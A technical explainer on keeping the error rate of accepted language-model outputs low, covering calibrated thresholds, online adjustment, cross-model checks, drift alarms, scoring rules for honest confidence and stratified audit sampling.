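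The weights also failed. Leong estimated them by training a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones using embeddings of 768 to 4,096 numbers per prompt. With only a few hundred prompts, the model could separate the two groups perfectly for three of the classifiers, so every old case got the same minimum weight, which is hardly different from no weighting. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers fixed this on a set of real jailbreak prompts, where the share of sets with the right label rose from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard and from 69 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma.

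Even weights that work use up evidence. The equivalent number of unweighted cases is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

For the classifier that recovered to 78.5 percent, 300 labeled cases were equivalent to only 46. Showing that an error rate is below 1 percent requires the equivalent of 299 cases with no errors.

#### Online versions

Leong also mentions a 2021 method by Gibbs and Candès that keeps adjusting as outcomes arrive and doesn't need exchangeability. In a simple version, a confidence threshold starts at 0.99, rises by 0.00099 after each wrong output and falls by 0.00001 after each right one. The two movements balance when one checked output in 100 is wrong.

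Confidence can't exceed 1, so the system stops accepting outputs once the threshold passes 1. The number of errors can therefore exceed 1 percent of the checked outputs by at most about 11. After 1,100 checked outputs the error rate is at most 2 percent, and after 11,000 it is at most 1.1 percent, whatever happens to the data.

This method requires someone to supply the right answer for accepted outputs soon after they are accepted. If people check only a random sample, the limit on the error rate applies to that sample. A long run of correct outputs also lowers the confidence threshold too far. After 50,000 of them, the threshold would fall from 0.99 to 0.49, and it would then take about 500 errors to bring it back. Setting a minimum threshold prevents this without weakening the limit. If the threshold rises above 1, a person has to find out what went wrong and restart the system.

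### A second model

Recalibration and better thresholds rely on the first model's own score, while a second model adds information that the score lacks. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

One method gives the first model's answer to a second model and trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the second model's internal activity. It then averages that probe's score with the score of a probe on the first model, using the weights that worked best on separate data. Across four models and two sets of questions, the average AUROC for telling self-consistent errors from correct answers rose from 0.81 to 0.86. When the probes were tested on a set of questions they hadn't trained on, it rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

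The improvement from adding a second model depended on which model was added. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised it to 0.836, and adding a 70-billion-parameter model from a different family raised it to 0.879. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model alone also did better than the probe on Qwen2.5-7B.

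A team without access to the models' internals can compare their answers. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answers differ in meaning from other models' answers, then subtracted how much the model's own answers differ from one another. Among the 5 percent of answers on which models were most consistent with themselves, this difference was clearly larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

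The table compares two ways of choosing which 80 percent of answers to accept. One uses ten samples from a single model, and the other uses two samples from each of five models. The figures are averages over five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Task | Wrong, one model's samples | Wrong, five models' samples |
|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 3.5% | 2.2% |
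| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 33.8% | 30.8% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 31.0% | 29.8% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 25.0% | 27.0% |

The error rate fell by more than a third on the two easiest tasks but rose slightly on misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the weak results there to questions with several valid answers, on which models can disagree without being wrong. Shared misconceptions would also weaken the results, because the models would agree on a wrong answer.

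The method also raised the AUROC of two older commercial models on short factual questions, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still poor.

A second model can lower the error rate among outputs above the confidence threshold only if it checks those outputs, rather than just the uncertain ones a router would send it.

### How often do models fail together?

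Errors by newer and larger models overlap more than Tan's 9.6 percent suggests. Sánchez compared the six frontier models on the 41 document questions when they had everything in the folder. The average correlation between the models' results was 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under a provisional regrading, where 0 would mean that they failed independently. Among the questions that at least one model got wrong, the share that four or more got wrong was 47 percent under the original grading and 14 percent after the regrading.

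Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 percent of questions. If their errors were independent, the second would be wrong on 20 percent of the questions the first got wrong. With a correlation of 0.21 between their errors, it would be wrong on about 37 percent of them, and with a correlation of 0.43, on about 54 percent.

Comparing two models' answers can catch an error only if the answers differ, and on multiple-choice questions two models that are both wrong often choose the same option. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both answered a graduate-level science question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 67 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 71 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 50 percent for Opus 4.7. Chance would give 27 to 38 percent. Each figure comes from only 12 to 15 questions, and some of the answer keys may be wrong.

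Ding's counts also give a rough error rate for cases when models from two companies agree. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 48 to 63 percent of 46 questions, and six to ten of the shared answers in each pairing were wrong. That is an error rate of about 21 to 45 percent, compared with about 50 percent for GPT-4.1 alone.

The two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Tan and colleagues counted only cases in which the second model made the same error every time, on fairly simple factual questions. Sánchez counted every joint failure, on questions that required several linked steps, and some of those questions are probably hard for everyone. One pair of older models and 41 questions are both thin evidence. The most likely reading is that a second model catches most confident factual errors but far fewer errors in difficult reasoning.

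Suppose 5 percent of accepted outputs are wrong and a second model confirms 90 percent of the right ones. How much this check lowers the error rate depends on the share of the first model's confident errors that the second model repeats.

| Errors the second model repeats | Error rate among confirmed outputs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 2.3% |
| 70% | 3.9% |

The error rate among accepted outputs would fall below 1 percent only if the second model repeated fewer than about 17 percent of the errors. A team can measure that share only on outputs whose right answers it knows.

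Multiple-choice answers can be checked with fewer resources, and without a second model, by reordering the options and asking again. When Ding did this, the most common answer had the same content across three orders for only 56 percent of GPT-4.1's questions and 35 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's. Reordering will often expose answers that a model picked because of their position, but it doesn't catch errors caused by a misconception, because the model gives the same wrong answer in any order.

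### Shift alarms

A shift alarm compares recent inputs or scores with earlier ones and warns when they differ. It doesn't reject any outputs, so it lowers the error rate only if someone acts on the warning.

An alarm that monitors inputs and scores detects changes in the data rather than losses of accuracy. *Calibrated Selective Classification* notes that a change in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy. A company may start receiving clearer scans, which would set off the alarm even though the outputs improved. Or it may change its rules for approving expenses, which would make the old answers wrong even though the inputs and scores look the same.

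A small change in traffic can raise the error rate substantially without triggering an alarm. Leong's score monitor checks the latest 100 scores at a time. In a simulation, at least 20 percent of the traffic had to change for the monitor to detect the change 80 percent of the time. Suppose 5 percent of accepted outputs come from a new kind of case on which the model is wrong 60 percent of the time, while the error rate on the rest stays at 1 percent. The overall error rate would rise from 1 to about 4 percent, and a monitor with that sensitivity would probably miss the change.

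An alarm that adds up evidence over time is more sensitive. CUSUM, a method from factory quality control, keeps a running total of how far each score is above its normal level and never lets the total drop below zero. The alarm goes off when the total passes a limit, which many small deviations can eventually cause. In the same simulation, CUSUM detected a change affecting only 4 percent of the traffic after about 930 items, which is under 15 minutes for a system that handles 100,000 items a day. The simulated scores were artificial, though, and real traffic varies more. That variation also raised the number of false alarms in Leong's test on mixed traffic.

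Some changes in the inputs do not affect the distribution of confidence scores. A monitor that compares embeddings as well as scores can detect a new kind of document even when its scores have the usual distribution.

The best use of an alarm is to decide when and where to collect new labels.

### Training for honest confidence

Developers can train a model to state or assign honest probabilities by rewarding it with a proper scoring rule, under which the true probability gets the best expected score.

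Suppose a model answers a question and states a confidence of *q*. A simple reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between *q* and that result. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

The model does best by stating *q* = *p*, and it still gains from being right more often. A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on *q*. The penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 affects whether a model answers but doesn't constrain the *q* it states.

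The choice of scoring rule matters when confidence is near 100 percent. Under the squared rule, a model that is right 97 percent of the time loses only 0.0004 points on average by reporting 99 percent, the same as it would lose by reporting 70 percent when the true rate is 68. The logarithmic rule gives ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, where *q* is the reported confidence. With this rule, reporting 99 percent instead of 97 loses about 14 times as many points as reporting 70 instead of 68, and a wrong answer reported with 100 percent confidence receives an infinite penalty. A developer who wants to rely on a 99 percent threshold therefore has good reason to prefer the logarithmic rule.

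The usual loss in supervised fine-tuning is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. This probably explains much of why supervised fine-tuning calibrated Qwen3-4B so much better than reinforcement learning did in the 2026 experiment by Xie and colleagues.

After supervised training, near-certain answers became more accurate on other tasks as well as on the yes-or-no questions. Before the training, many of the ten confidence groups on each of the seven tasks had an average confidence that rounded to 100.0 percent, but accuracy in those groups ranged from 45 percent on trivia to 99.7 percent on yes-or-no questions. After it, accuracy was 97.5 to 100 percent in the groups with an average confidence of 99 percent or more. The lowest accuracy was on sorting news articles, where the average confidence was 99.3 percent. The error rate there was 2.5 percent, still more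 than three times the 0.7 percent implied by the confidence.

On three of the seven tasks, no group reached 0.99 confidence any more. On trivia without reference documents, the most confident tenth of the answers had an average confidence of 0.938 and was right 97.6 percent of the time. A pipeline with a 99 percent threshold would accept hardly any of these answers. That is reasonable for a model that gets nearly half of such questions wrong, but it would be a large drop for a company that had been accepting half of the answers.

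Thresholds also became more useful after the training. In one test, the model looked up documents only when its confidence was below a threshold. Before the training, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25 to 31 percent, because almost every score was near 0 or 1. After the training, the same change increased the share from 2 to 84 percent.

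The training can damage a model's other abilities. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the original solutions to a set of school math problems, its accuracy on that kind of problem fell from 92.5 to 83.1 percent. When they used the model's own correct solutions instead, accuracy rose to 94.6 percent.

Honest training can't separate cases that a model is unable to tell apart. In the earlier example of ordinary and misleading cases with an overall error rate of 1.3 percent, a model that can't distinguish the two kinds should give 98.7 percent confidence for all of them, so a 99 percent threshold rejects every output. The training also calibrates the model to one mix of cases, and the calibration that *CALIBER* achieved varied widely between unfamiliar sets of questions.

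### Continuing audits

Teams that review only low-confidence outputs never find confident errors, because they accept high-confidence outputs without review. Hiring more reviewers does not change this. The reviewers would see the same cases whether 0.1 percent or 10 percent of the accepted outputs were wrong. If the team then retrains the model on the reviewed cases, it corrects only the mistakes that the model made with low confidence.

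The remedy is an audit sample, a random selection of accepted outputs that people check against the truth. Suppose a system accepts 100,000 outputs a day and the team can check 500 of them. At two minutes each, the checks take about 17 hours a day, or the work of two to three people.

The team can check a larger share of the accepted outputs that seem more likely to be wrong. It might mark an output as suspect if a second model disputes it, or if it comes from a new customer or an unfamiliar type of document. Suppose 5,000 of a day's 100,000 accepted outputs are suspect and 10 percent of those are wrong, while 0.3 percent of the other 95,000 are wrong. The true error rate is then 0.785 percent. The team checks 200 suspect outputs and 300 ordinary ones, chosen at random within each group.

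| Group | Accepted | Checked | Errors found | Outputs per check | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95,000 | 300 | 1 | 316.7 | 317 |
| Suspect | 5,000 | 200 | 20 | 25 | 500 |
| All | 100,000 | 500 | 21 | | 817 |

Dividing 21 errors by 500 checks gives 4.2 percent, which is far too high because the team deliberately checked suspect outputs at a higher rate than ordinary ones. Each error has to count for as many outputs as its check represents. The 20 errors found among suspect outputs count for 25 each, and the one found among ordinary outputs counts for 317, so the estimate is 817 errors, or 0.82 percent.

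A single day's estimate is very uncertain, since finding one more error among the ordinary outputs would raise it to 1.1 percent. After 30 days, the team would have checked 9,000 ordinary outputs and 6,000 suspect ones. If the rates stayed the same, the 95 percent interval would be about 0.67 to 0.90 percent, enough to show that the month's error rate was below 1 percent.

A simple random sample of 500 would include only about 25 suspect outputs, of which two or three would be wrong. Twenty errors a day make it much easier to find out what the errors have in common. The team can then send that kind of case to a person, which lowers the error rate directly. Sending all 5,000 suspect outputs for review would lower the error rate among the rest to 0.3 percent.

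The ordinary sample is still necessary, because the team's idea of what is suspicious may be wrong. It also helps the team detect drops in accuracy. Suppose the team investigates whenever four or more of the 300 outputs in a day's ordinary sample are wrong. At the normal error rate of 0.3 percent, this will happen on about 1 percent of days. If the error rate jumps to 5 percent, the team will almost certainly detect it the same day. A rise to 1 percent would take about three days to detect, on average.

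Daily sampling takes longer to detect errors confined to a rare group. Suppose a software update makes the model misread every invoice from one supplier, and 100 of those a day are among the ordinary outputs. A daily sample of 300 has about a 27 percent chance of including at least one of them, so the first would turn up after about four days on average, when about 400 invoices would already be wrong. A zero-error sample of 299 outputs, taken once before launch, could not have detected these errors because the update came later.
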